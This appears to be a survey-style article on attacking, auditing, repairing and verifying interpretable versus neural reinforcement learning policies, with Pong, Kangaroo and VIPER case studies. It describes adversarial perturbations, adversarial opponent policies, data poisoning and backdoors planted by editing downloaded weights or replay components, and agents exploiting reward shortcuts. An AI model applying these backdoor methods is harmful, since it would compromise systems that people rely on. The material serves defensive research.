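# The security of interpretable and black-box reinforcement learning agents

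## Background: learned policies and the ways they are attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. Engineers use it for video games, robots, driving and trading, and for the past decade they have mostly combined it with neural networks, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Some policies are short enough for a person to check line by line, but most are neural networks whose computation nobody can follow. An attacker may try to make the agent fail, or may have hidden a weakness in it. Whether a readable policy is safer against such attacks, as it appears to be, depends on what the attacker can do and how safety is defined.

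### The vocabulary, in one game

In Pong, two players each slide a paddle along one edge of a screen and knock a ball back and forth. The state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what happens next, which here means where the ball and paddles are and how the ball is moving. The observation is what the agent receives, and it is often less than the state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, treats partial observation as the standard case because agents in many practical tasks have no direct access to the complete state. A Pong agent usually receives the picture on the screen. A single picture does not show which way the ball is going, so Mnih and colleagues gave their Deep Q-Network (DQN), built to play Atari games from pixels, four consecutive frames at a time.

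At each step the agent takes an action (up, down or stay) and receives a reward: say +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time. The return adds up the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a point the agent wins sixty steps from now adds about 0.55 to the return. A policy, π, assigns each observation an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the other training method common in security experiments, adjusts the action probabilities directly.

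A simple policy can play Pong decently by moving the paddle up if the ball is above the paddle's middle and down otherwise. It uses one decision feature, the vertical distance between ball and paddle. A DQN agent may play just as well, and may even compute something like that distance in its layers, but no one can tell by looking at the weights.

Security and safety overlap, but Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, distinguish them by intention. Research on safe reinforcement learning tries to keep an agent from learning behaviour that breaks some criterion, such as avoiding collisions, while security research deals with adversaries who want to cause the collision. A car with a provably safe policy can still crash if an adversary tampers with its sensor readings. The paper also gives reasons why defences for image classifiers do not simply carry over to reinforcement learning.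 An agent's training data shift as it explores, even when nobody interferes, so a shift is not in itself a sign of tampering. Many agents keep some randomness in their actions after training, so an odd action is weak evidence of an attack. When rewards come late, as in chess, there may be no score to compare against until the game is over.

### Two meanings of "black box"

"Black box" has one meaning for people who explain policies and another for people who attack them. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) uses the term for a model that obscures the reasons for its decisions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses it to describe the attacker in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it queries and collect the answers,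 while a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture. Wu and colleagues use both senses of "black box" in a single survey. "White-box" is also ambiguous. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a study of readable policies for scheduling, calls linear models "white-box and interpretable", referring to how readable they are rather than to who has access to them.

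It is cleaner to call the policy interpretable or opaque and to keep the boxes for access, because all four combinations occur.

| | White-box access: the attacker can see the policy's internals | Black-box access: the attacker sees only its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable policy** | A decision tree for a landing craft, printed in a paper | The same tree inside a sealed controller; outsiders see only which engines fire |
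| **Opaque policy** | A network whose weights anyone can download from a public repository such as Hugging Face | A network on a company's server that returns one action per query |

The lower left cell is the easiest to overlook. The engineers who trained a network have all its weights but still cannot say why it moved the paddle up. An attacker with the same weights doesn't need to understand them. He can compute a gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each part of the input, and follow it to an input that produces the wrong action. White-box access is therefore very useful to an attacker even when an auditor can learn almost nothing from it.

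What NIST calls grey-box access falls between the columns. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, for example, or know which features the system uses. A policy can also change columns if an attacker copies it. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and colleagues that needs only the policy's behaviour. A classifier guesses the training algorithm from the sequence of actions, and imitation learning then builds a copy that acts much like the original. Attacks developed on a copy often succeed against the target. In 2017 experiments by Behzadan and Munir, more than 70% of the disturbances made for one DQN policy also misled a second one. A small decision tree is presumably no harder to copy than a network, so an owner who relies on keeping a readable policy secret is taking a risk.

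### Policies that people can inspect

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and separates policies that are readable in themselves from readable surrogates that imitate an opaque policy. It lists 54 works on readable policies and 34 on surrogates. Half of the surrogates are decision trees.

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on features, where each answer leads to another test or to an action. For Pong, the first test might be whether the ball is coming towards the paddle, and the next whether it is above or below the paddle. A list of if-then rules works in much the same way. *BASIL* (2025) evolves such rules and reports optimal policies for classical control tasks within seconds on ordinary hardware. The drawback of decision trees is that they can get very large. A full tree with four levels of tests has 16 leaves and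 one with fifteen levels has 32,768, so researchers also work on removing branches, as in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026).

Programs add structure such as conditions nested inside conditions. The method in *Scheduling That Speaks* turns the raw state into concepts that people understand, applies linear models to those concepts and arranges the results in a program. Deeper programs can express stronger policies but are harder to read, so the paper's experiments stop at a depth of four.

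Formulas are more compact still. *ReShap* (2026) writes out a decision boundary of a PPO agent that lands a simulated spacecraft:

f = 0.137 + 3.54x + 6.66y − 3.27vₓ + 37.1v_y − 4.07θ − 3.52ω + 6.20c_L + 4.52c_R

Here x and y are the craft's position, vₓ and v_y its velocity, θ and ω its tilt and spin, and the two c terms indicate whether each leg touches the ground. Vertical speed has by far the largest weight, although the weights are comparable only if the features have similar scales. The same work gives a boundary for an agent that plays the Atari game RoadRunner, using variables such as x₁₃ and x₁₅. This boundary is no harder to calculate, but readers need to know what the variables stand for to interpret it.

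A concept bottleneck is a layer of features that people have named, such as the height of a ball, and all information must pass through it before the agent makes a decision. When the agent's input is images, a separate component, called an object extractor, has to compute the values of these features. The extractor is often a neural network, so people may be able to follow how the policy gets from the features to a decision but not how the features were computed from the image.

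One can also train the opaque policy first and then distil it, which means training a simpler policy to imitate it. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) extracts linear policies this way from previously collected experience and tests them on classic control tasks and financial trading. VIPER, a method from 2018, distils networks into decision trees in order to prove properties of the trees. A distilled policy's value to an auditor depends on which of the two policies is deployed. If the owner deploys the distilled policy, how closely it follows the network doesn't matter to the audit. If the network stays in control, the distilled policy only describes it, and its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the network, limits what the auditor can learn from it.

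Post-hoc explanations leave the network in place and describe parts of its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues sort them by what they identify: the features of an observation that influenced an action, often shown as a heat map over the screen; the steps in a game that mattered most for the result; or the training examples that shaped the policy. Researchers usually test an explanation's fidelity by scrambling the pixels or steps it marks as critical. The further the agent's performance falls, the better the explanation scores. This tests only whether the marked parts are important, so an explanation can pass by marking the right corner of the screen without revealing what the network does with that corner.

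### What the attacker can change

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can access and wants. NIST groups attackers' aims into breaking availability, violating integrity (making the system produce what the attacker wants) and compromising privacy, which includes copying models. Most research on attacks against learned policies concerns integrity, and the attacker reaches the policy by one of four routes.

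An attacker can change the agent's observations. The world remains in state s, but the policy receives s + δ, where the attacker chooses δ within a budget. The budget may, for example, cap the change to any feature at ε, limit the number of pixels changed per frame, or allow changes only once every so many frames. On a single step, the attack works if the action with the highest Q-value at s + δ differs from the one at s. Over a whole game, the attacker may want to lower the agent's return, make it take a particular wrong action, or steer it to a chosen state. Huang and colleagues (2017) and Behzadan and Munir (2017) showed that small changes of this kind mislead game-playing networks. Lin and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst, and did as much damage by changing a quarter of the observations as by changing all of them. They also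 steered agents to a chosen state within 40 steps, with about 70% success in three of five Atari games. The attack failed in the other two, which they attributed to random enemies that their prediction model could not predict.

An attacker who cannot alter the victim's inputs can still attack it by acting in the same environment. He can train an adversarial policy, an opponent trained only to beat one fixed victim, as Gleave and colleagues did in simulated contests between humanoid robots. He controls only his own player's moves, and everything the victim observes is accurate. The measure of success is how often the victim loses, compared with how often it loses to ordinary opponents of similar skill. Behzadan and Munir describe another attack that leaves sensor readings accurate, in which the attacker rearranges obstacles on a road to divert a self-driving car.

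Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker corrupts observations, rewards, stored experience or the training code. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plain poisoning, which lowers general performance and is often obvious at once, from a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. The attacker in the paper only has to supply a ready-made agent for the victim to practise against. This agent makes only legal moves and occasionally plays a trigger sequence. If the victim responds with the actions the attacker wants to plant, the agent starts losing on purpose, so the victim's learning reinforces that response. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the trigger worked in over 90% of cases at best and cut the victim's return by 80%.

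Altering the finished model requires no part in the training at all. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, suppose an attacker who downloads a trained network, edits a few of its weights and uploads it again under a deceptively similar name. He turns one neuron in each layer into a switch that reacts to a pattern of pixels:

s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

The mask m is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, Δ holds the pattern's pixel values, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so the rest of the screen stays the same. The edit takes minutes of computing and no training data. A companion attack corrupts a software component that stores experience during training, rather than editing the network. An owner who suspects a backdoor and retrains with the same component therefore reintroduces it. Both attacks were tested on six Atari games.

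To succeed, a backdoor must reliably cause the planted behaviour when the trigger appears and leave the agent's score normal otherwise, since a drop in ordinary play would give people a reason to inspect it. The attacker must also be able to produce the trigger once the agent is in use, which can be easy in a game but hard in a factory.

### Four tasks and four claims

Auditing a policy means examining it for faults, including planted ones. The natural measures are the share of known faults the auditor finds, the number of false alarms and the hours the audit takes. Attacking a policy means making it actually fail. An attack is measured by its success rate for a given limit on the size of the change, the number of steps disturbed, the number of queries or the amount of data corrupted. Repairing a policy means removing a fault while keeping the policy's skill, so a repair needs two scores,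 one under the conditions that used to cause the failure and one in ordinary play.

A policy's robustness does not depend on who examines it. A policy is ε-robust at a state when changing each feature by at most ε cannot alter the action. For example, the one-sentence Pong policy moves the paddle up when the ball is three pixels above the paddle's middle. If an attacker can shift each reported position by one pixel, the gap shrinks to one pixel at worst and the paddle still moves up, so the policy is robust at that state for ε = 1. If the attacker can shift each position by two pixels, the gap can become −1 and the paddle moves down, so the policy is not robust there for ε = 2.

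A changed action is not always a costly one, however. While the ball is travelling away from the agent, a wrong move or two may cost no points. For that reason Wu and colleagues state the aim of robust training in terms of return:

max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ)

J is the expected return of policy π under disturbance δ, and the inner minimum is the lowest return an attacker can force within its budget. That minimum is hard to find by experiment. Testing an attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, and only a proof can guarantee that it is no worse. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences tested against weak attacks, which stronger attacks then broke. It asks for tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

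The claim that readable decision features improve security combines four separate claims. The audit claim is that people who can read the features will find faults that go unnoticed in a network. The repair claim is that they can then correct the faulty line and leave the rest alone. *BASIL* makes both claims, arguing that domain experts can verify, audit or manually edit its rules. Wu and colleagues make the matching complaint about networks, that their opacity makes weaknesses harder to detect, locate and mitigate.

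In the attack version, a readable policy can help either side. A defender who reads the policy may find its weak states before an attacker does, but an attacker with the same text can search it too, and Cheng and colleagues report that more faithful explanations of a network have led to more effective attacks on it. The robustness version makes the strongest claim, that at equal skill a policy built on a few meaningful features should keep more of its return under the worst disturbance than a network does. This does not follow from the other three versions, because an auditor can read a rule correctly and still find that a two-pixel error reverses its output.

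## Finding faults by reading a policy's decision features

The main evidence that people can find faults by reading a policy comes from the game Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents out of named features. When they read their Pong agent's decision tree, they saw that its choices hardly depended on the ball. Ordinary neural networks had the same fault, which heat maps of the screen had not revealed.

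### From the screen to the action

The agents are SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. They have two concept bottlenecks in a row, one for objects and one for relations between objects:

s → Ω → Γ → a

An object extractor turns the screen images s into a list of objects, Ω. Each object has a type, a position now and one step earlier, a height and width, a colour and an orientation. Fixed functions, which people choose in advance, then turn the objects into relations, Γ, such as the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects and the speed and velocity of each one. The action selector then uses the relations to pick the action a. It can also receive object properties directly, for tasks where an object's height itself matters.

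Suppose the extractor places the ball at x = 60, y = 100 at one step and at x = 64, y = 98 at the next, while the agent's paddle is at y = 110. The relations then include a ball velocity of (4, −2) and a vertical distance of 12 pixels between ball and paddle. The action selector receives numbers like these instead of the image.

Only the action selector learns from the game's rewards. It starts as a neural network with two layers of 64 units, which Delfosse and colleagues train with PPO for 20 million frames because networks are easier to train than trees. At this stage, a person can read the agent's inputs but not the rule it uses to choose actions. Saulières also separates these properties, putting readable policies in one category and decision problems with readable states and actions in another. Delfosse and colleagues then distil the network into a decision tree, so a person can follow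 the tests that lead to each choice. In the game Skiing, for example, one path ended in "right" because the skier was more than 15 pixels away from the left flag.

On nine Atari games, with three training runs per agent, SCoBots did about as well as PPO networks that play from pixels, or better. They scored 17.2 against the networks' 16.4 in Pong, 32.8 against 33.6 in Freeway, and 5,080 against 2,127 in Asterix. The comparison somewhat favors SCoBots, since 20 million frames is a short training run for a network that has to learn to interpret pixels as well as to play. On an older version of the games, with other settings, the networks reached 10,433 in Asterix. The nine games also leave out MsPacman, where an agent would need a description of the maze as well as the objects.

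### The agent that followed the wrong paddle

In Pong, the path that Delfosse and colleagues read depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's, even though a player has to hit the ball. They found that the game's program makes the enemy follow the ball's height with a small delay. To measure this, they ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The correlation between the enemy's height and the ball's was 0.996. The enemy's height therefore accounts for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height, so an agent that keeps level with the enemy also keeps roughly level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suspect that the agents came to rely on the enemy's paddle because the ball flickers on an Atari screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable guide.

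Nobody could have discovered this from the scores, because following the enemy wins ordinary games. The researchers therefore hid the enemy from view while it went on playing. The SCoBots, the PPO networks and a DQN agent all fell to the level of random play. In Pong, a random player scores −20.7 on average, close to the worst possible score of −21. The paper shows the results for the altered games in a bar chart, without exact figures.

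To repair the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects, along with features that Pong does not require, such as colour, and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 before, and could also play with the enemy hidden. The second result is almost guaranteed, because an agent that receives no information about the enemy gets the same inputs whether or not the enemy is visible. The test confirms that the new agents no longer depend on the enemy, but they could still have other faults that hiding the enemy does not reveal.

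The repair also falls short of the repair claim, because the researchers removed an input and retrained the agent, which took just under six hours, rather than correcting the tree itself. A second repair kept every feature. To make rewards less rare, Delfosse and colleagues gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. An untrained agent then made a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,200, and agents trained with this reward did not learn to rely on the enemy either. The owner of an opaque network could use the same reward if another program can locate the ball.

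### What the heat maps missed

A deep agent playing Pong could not return the ball once the enemy paddle was out of sight, but its heat maps, known as importance maps, did not reveal this fault. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy of watching the ball and aiming past the enemy.

Delfosse and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt how faithful the maps are and how much detail they can give. Lack of detail is enough to explain the mistake. A network that uses the enemy's paddle to set its own paddle's height may still need the ball to time its moves. All three objects then matter, and the map is correct but doesn't show how the network uses each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same criticism of importance maps. A tree is more specific, because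 "distance from my paddle to the ball" and "distance from my paddle to the enemy's" are different features, and a reader can see which of them the rule tests. However, the maps in the 2024 paper came from DQN agents and the tree from a SCoBot, so nobody tried both methods on the same policy.

### Faults in the reward

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent has rescued the joey. Networks trained on the older version of the game scored 13,297, compared with 3,035 for a human player, but Delfosse and colleagues report that high-scoring networks did not complete the level.

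Removing features does not help when the reward encourages the wrong behaviour. Delfosse and colleagues used the kangaroo's coordinates to add a reward for moving up and towards the next ladder, which is to the left on some floors and to the right on others. SCoBots with this guidance scored 4,050 on average and completed the level. Unguided ones averaged 2,777, with large differences between runs, and the pixel networks averaged 790. Ten of the guided agents' 18 possible actions were also removed, including eight that combined a move with the fire button, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the new reward and how much from the smaller choice of actions.

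Named features clearly made this repair easier to write. They helped less in finding the fault, since anyone who watches a few games can see that the kangaroo never climbs. The same was true in Skiing, where the first correction also replaced one fault with another. A reward for getting close to the flags produced a skier that stopped between them, so the researchers had to add a second reward for speed. The final agents scored −6,530, much better than the −23,004 of both the networks and the unguided SCoBots.

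Human guidance can also make an agent worse by removing useful features. In Boxing, the guided SCoBots scored 69.0 and the unguided ones 97.1. The people who pruned the features had removed past positions, speed and velocity, which left the agent with no direct information about movement and may explain its lower score.

### The audit argument, premise by premise

Reading a policy's decision features works as an audit only if each feature represents what its name describes and the decision uses only those features. The reader must also be able to follow the rule and recognise a bad one.

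Delfosse and colleagues largely assumed that the features in the SCoBots experiments measured what their names describe. They took the object descriptions from OCAtari, a software package for Atari games, and treated the extractor as already trained. They did test agents with noisy object detection, but those agents used the neural action selector, so the result does not directly apply to the trees. Small errors in position can matter a good deal once a function combines them. If the ball moves two pixels per step and each reported position may be off by one pixel, the calculated speed can be anything from zero to four pixels per step. The flickering ball suggests that imperfect extraction can also affect which rule the agent learns, because training may settle on a cleaner feature that happens to correlate with an unreliable one. An attacker may also target the extractor instead of the tree.

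Some decision trees test features that have no meaningful names. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) fits trees to agents that play MsPacman from pixels. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those. One path for a PPO agent checks whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and ends in action 7. A person can follow these steps by hand but can't tell from them whether the agent is running from a ghost or heading for fruit.

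A bottleneck best supports the premise that a decision uses only the named features, because this holds by construction. An auditor can therefore rule out some influences on a decision without reading the tree. An agent whose features do not include colour cannot base a decision on colour, as long as its extractor still recognises a ball that has changed colour. Pixel networks offer no such assurance. When Blüml and colleagues turned the paddle and ball red in Breakout, a PPO network's score dropped from 391 to 4. Colour changes had very little effect on the agents that worked with objects.

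Designers can weaken the guarantee, however. Zabounidis and colleagues (2023), whose work Delfosse and colleagues discuss, offer an optional channel that bypasses the concepts and carries extra, unnamed information to the action selector. SCoBots omit this channel. The guarantee also disappears if the tree only describes a network that still chooses the actions. Qian and Zhao build their MsPacman trees from 36 boundary points, one for each pair of the nine actions, and label each point with the action the original network would take there. The trees therefore match the network at the boundaries as far as the fitting succeeds, and the match needs checking in other situations.

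Language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they act are a hard case for this premise. Their reasoning is in ordinary prose, so it is easier to read than most decision trees. But the network that wrote the text also chooses the action, and it can use the original input and its own internal state as well as the text. The written reasoning may well influence the action, but the design does not force the decision to pass through it, as a bottleneck forces decisions to pass through its features. In a tree, the path that a person reads is the calculation that determines the action. To check an account of a language model, researchers need a model for which they already know the right answer. *Pando* (2026) describes making such models by fine-tuning language models on yes-or-no decisions that follow randomly generated decision trees, with one to four levels of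 tests on ten named fields, such as a film's release year. The experimenters then know which fields the correct decision depends on. The paper does not claim that the resulting models contain such trees, so even an account that names the right fields may not describe how the model computes its answer.

The rule's size mostly determines whether a reader can follow it. Three objects form three pairs, ten form 45, and each pair adds several relations. Delfosse and colleagues prune features partly because too many make the tree hard to inspect, and in some games they keep only the two or four objects closest to the player. They still leave shallower trees to future work. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* argues that trees extracted from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and calls for policies that a person can work through by hand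 as well as read.

Reading a single path is much easier than reading a whole tree, but it covers only the situations that lead down that path. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, someone who reads 20 paths sees 2% of the leaves. Reading only some of the paths was enough in Pong, where the agent relied on the enemy all the time, but it would probably miss a fault planted in one rarely used leaf.

Recognising a bad rule takes knowledge that is not in the tree. A good Pong player has good reason to watch the enemy, so as to aim the ball away from it, and a test on the enemy's position therefore does not look wrong in itself. Delfosse and colleagues became suspicious because they knew the game and expected the rule to refer to the ball. They still had to study the enemy's movements, measure the correlation and hide the enemy before they could be sure.

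The experiments provide little evidence of how often readers find faults this way. In Pong, the researchers were reading an agent they had built themselves, and they do not report how many strange-looking rules turned out to be harmless or how many faults they missed. Measuring a detection rate would require trials in which the auditors do not know where the faults are. Qian and Zhao did test their trees on people, but not for finding faults. Participants used the tree to work out the agent's next action, and they watched clips of two agents and rated how much they trusted each one. A participant could do well on the first task without knowing what Feature 12 is. The trust ratings could even mislead an owner if people trusted a faulty policy.

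### Could a test have found the same fault?

It could, without any access to the policy's internals. Blüml and colleagues made more than 200 altered Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals, by changing values in the game's memory while it runs. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the enemy's paddle stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. In their "no danger" version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and the coconuts they throw are inactive, so the way to the joey is safe. The scores below are for six kinds of deep agent trained only on the original games. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the scores from 30 episodes and three seeds.

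| Agent | Pong | Pong, lazy enemy | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 9,669 | 19 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 7,456 | 6 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 6,244 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 14,269 | 15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 13,588 | 81 |

Five of the six agents went from winning at Pong to losing badly. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the others, lost little or nothing, judging by the overlapping uncertainty ranges of its two scores. So not every opaque agent has this fault, and the test can identify those that do. The Kangaroo scores suggest that the agents relied on punching monkeys for points. With no monkeys to punch, they earned almost no points, even though the rescue had become easier.

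A lower score on an altered game can have more than one cause. When the enemy is invisible, a network might fail simply because the pictures are unlike any from its training. The lazy enemy is a better test because everything on the screen looks familiar and only the link between the enemy's height and the ball's is broken. A change can also unintentionally make a game harder, so Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play 15 of the altered games after practising on the originals. People's scores rose in 13 games, including the altered Pong and Kangaroo, and fell in two. One of the two was Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that chase the player. All five deep agents tested on it dropped to zero, but this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the Pong result because people also scored lower on the altered version.

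Blüml and colleagues go further and argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose shortcuts like these explicitly in opaque agents, but someone has to think of the right alteration. Blüml and colleagues describe the dependence on the enemy as a finding of the 2024 work, so reading a policy revealed it first and the systematic test came afterwards. Testers no longer need to read a policy to think of this test, because *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified version of the Atari games, lists ten ready-made changes to Pong, including a lazy enemy, a randomly moving enemy and an enemy in a shifted position.

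A tester with no theory could also have found the fault by hiding each object in turn, which takes three tests in Pong. A task with twenty objects would need 20 such tests, or 190 if the failure appears only when two particular objects are missing, and a tester can't remove the other cars from a real road. Reading a decision tree can shorten the list of tests considerably, as it did when Delfosse and colleagues tested the enemy first. Someone must still judge what a sound agent would do in each test. Every player fails when the ball is hidden, and only a person who knows the game can say that hiding the enemy shouldn't cause the same failure.

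Tests of this kind also find faults in readable agents. SCoBots lost 20% of their performance across all the altered games, the smallest loss of any agent that Blüml and colleagues tried. In the 15 games that people also played, SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine and more in the other six. These agents were decision trees with named features, so anyone could read the rules behind the failures, but Blüml and colleagues found the failures by changing the games.

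## Proving properties of decision-tree policies

Altering a game to test a policy, or reading part of its tree, checks only some situations. Verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every state in a chosen set. Decision trees suit such proofs because they divide all possible observations into a finite number of regions and take one action throughout each region. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) designed the distillation method VIPER for this purpose in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They proved that a tree produced by VIPER never loses a simple version of Pong, but only after repairing a fault that the original network did not have.

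### How VIPER copies a network

VIPER needs two things from a trained network: the action it takes in any given state, and its estimate of Q(s, a) for each possible action. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play several games and record the states. The network plays in the first round and the latest tree plays in every later round.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
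3. Draw a training set from all these states, picking states more often if a mistake there is costly.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set.

For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each and kept the best tree. The tree has to play in the later rounds because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach. If the tree lets the paddle drift into a corner, the training set needs examples of what the network would do from there. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, copies trained only on the network's own runs did worse.

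The weight in the third step is

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return if the network makes all the decisions, so the weight is how much return the worst action would lose. Suppose the ball in Pong is flying away from the agent, V is 0.90 and the worst action has a Q-value of 0.88. The weight is then 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, V might still be 0.90 but the worst action might have a Q-value of −0.10, which makes the weight 1.00. VIPER then picks the second state 50 times as often as the first, so the tree uses most of its tests on states where a bad action would lose a lot of return.

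The weighting makes the trees much smaller. To reach a perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while DAgger, an older method that weights all states equally, needed 7,967. To score 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively. Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a weighted copy can lose compared with its network. The proof requires a learner whose training error has no false minima. Decision trees do not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not extend to VIPER's trees.

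### How far an observation must move to change the action

For a decision tree, a program can calculate exactly the largest ε for which the policy is ε-robust at a given state. Each leaf covers a range of values for each feature, and the program measures how far the current state is from every leaf that has a different action:

ε(s₀, ℓ) = min over s in leaf ℓ of max over i of |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ|

ε(s₀) = min of ε(s₀, ℓ) over all leaves ℓ with a different action

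Here s₀ is the current state and i runs over the features. Reaching a leaf may require changing several features at once, and the distance to the leaf is the largest of these changes. ε is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. In the 2018 paper, the linear program for the first line has "max" where it should have "min". This must be a slip, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the largest ε would be infinite.

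Suppose a rule uses two features, the height d of the ball above the paddle and the ball's upward speed v. If d is at most 2 and v is at most 1, the paddle stays; otherwise it goes up. At d = 1.5 and v = 0.2, it stays. Making it go up requires raising d by just over 0.5 or v by just over 0.8, so the nearest change of action is 0.5 away. Noise of up to 0.6 in each feature can raise d to 2.1 and send the paddle up, but noise of up to 0.4 can raise d only to 1.9 and v only to 0.6, so the paddle stays. From d = 3 and v = 5, an attacker who wants the paddle to stay has to lower d by 1 and v by 4, so the distance is 4, the larger of the two changes.

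Bastani and colleagues did this for their 769-node Pong tree, which had averaged a perfect 21 points over 50 games. The tree's features are the ball's position and velocity, each in two directions, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The paper lists these eight features but gives the total as seven. At five randomly chosen states, ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds.

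For comparison, Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network on the same features and checked it at the same five states with Reluplex, a leading network verifier of the time. Four of the checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Reluplex also found the distance only to within 0.1, while the tree's figure was accurate to 0.00001. VIPER had copied a different network, which played from the screen image. The paper does not report the ε of the network tested with Reluplex, so these results don't show whether the tree was more or less robust than that network.

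Calculating ε does not make it larger. An owner who learns that ε is 0.5 at some state can move a threshold, but this can lower ε at other states. In the two-feature example, moving the threshold for d from 2 to 3 raises ε from 0.5 to 0.8 at d = 1.5 and v = 0.2, but lowers it from 1.5 to 0.5 at d = 3.5 and v = 0.2. The policy has to change its action somewhere, and states close to that boundary will always have a small ε. The owner can, however, place the boundaries where a wrong action does little harm.

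The size of ε also needs interpretation, because the same value applies to features with different units. If software calculates the paddle's motion from successive positions, an attacker who can shift each reported position by one pixel can change the velocity by 2, the acceleration by 4 and the jerk by 8. An ε of 0.5 then guarantees that the action won't change only for position errors of up to a sixteenth of a pixel, although the tree may tolerate more.

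### A losing position in toy Pong

Robustness at a state does not show whether a policy will win the game. Proving that a policy never loses requires equations for how the game moves from each state to the next, and Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong. They therefore wrote a toy version in which a single player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. The court is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step.

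A solver can check only a finite number of steps, so the verification uses a statement that applies to each bounce in turn. The statement is that whenever the ball is in the upper half and moving down, it must be moving up again within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball needs to travel down and back. The game has no friction, so a ball that bounces off the paddle returns to the upper half, and the statement applies again. If it holds for every starting state in the upper half, the policy never loses. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then searched for a starting state that violates the statement.

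VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests, lasting the full 250 steps, but Z3 found a losing state. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not lose from this state, so copying the network into a tree introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that the network may lose from other states, since they had not proved it correct.

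They examined the losing game by hand and found a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added one node at the top of the tree to pick a safer action in that region. When they ran the solver again, it proved that no losing state remained. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also solved the problem, though the owner of a real system can seldom change the task to suit the policy. Each proof took less than five seconds.

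This result supports the repair claim much more directly than the SCoBots work, in which researchers removed an input and retrained the agent. Here, the researchers changed one part of the policy, left the rest alone and proved the result correct. The result supports the audit claim less strongly, because a solver found the fault. A tree with 31 nodes is small enough to read, but the paper does not report whether anyone had read it beforehand. The tree's structure helped people write the correction once they had an example of the failure.

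Simplifying the tree later could undo such a repair. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* describes a method that removes a tree's least visited nodes as long as the tree maintains its score. The toy Pong tree already had a perfect score when it was faulty, so removing the node that fixed it would not lower the score. An owner who prunes a verified tree therefore has to verify it again.

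### The tree and the network it copies

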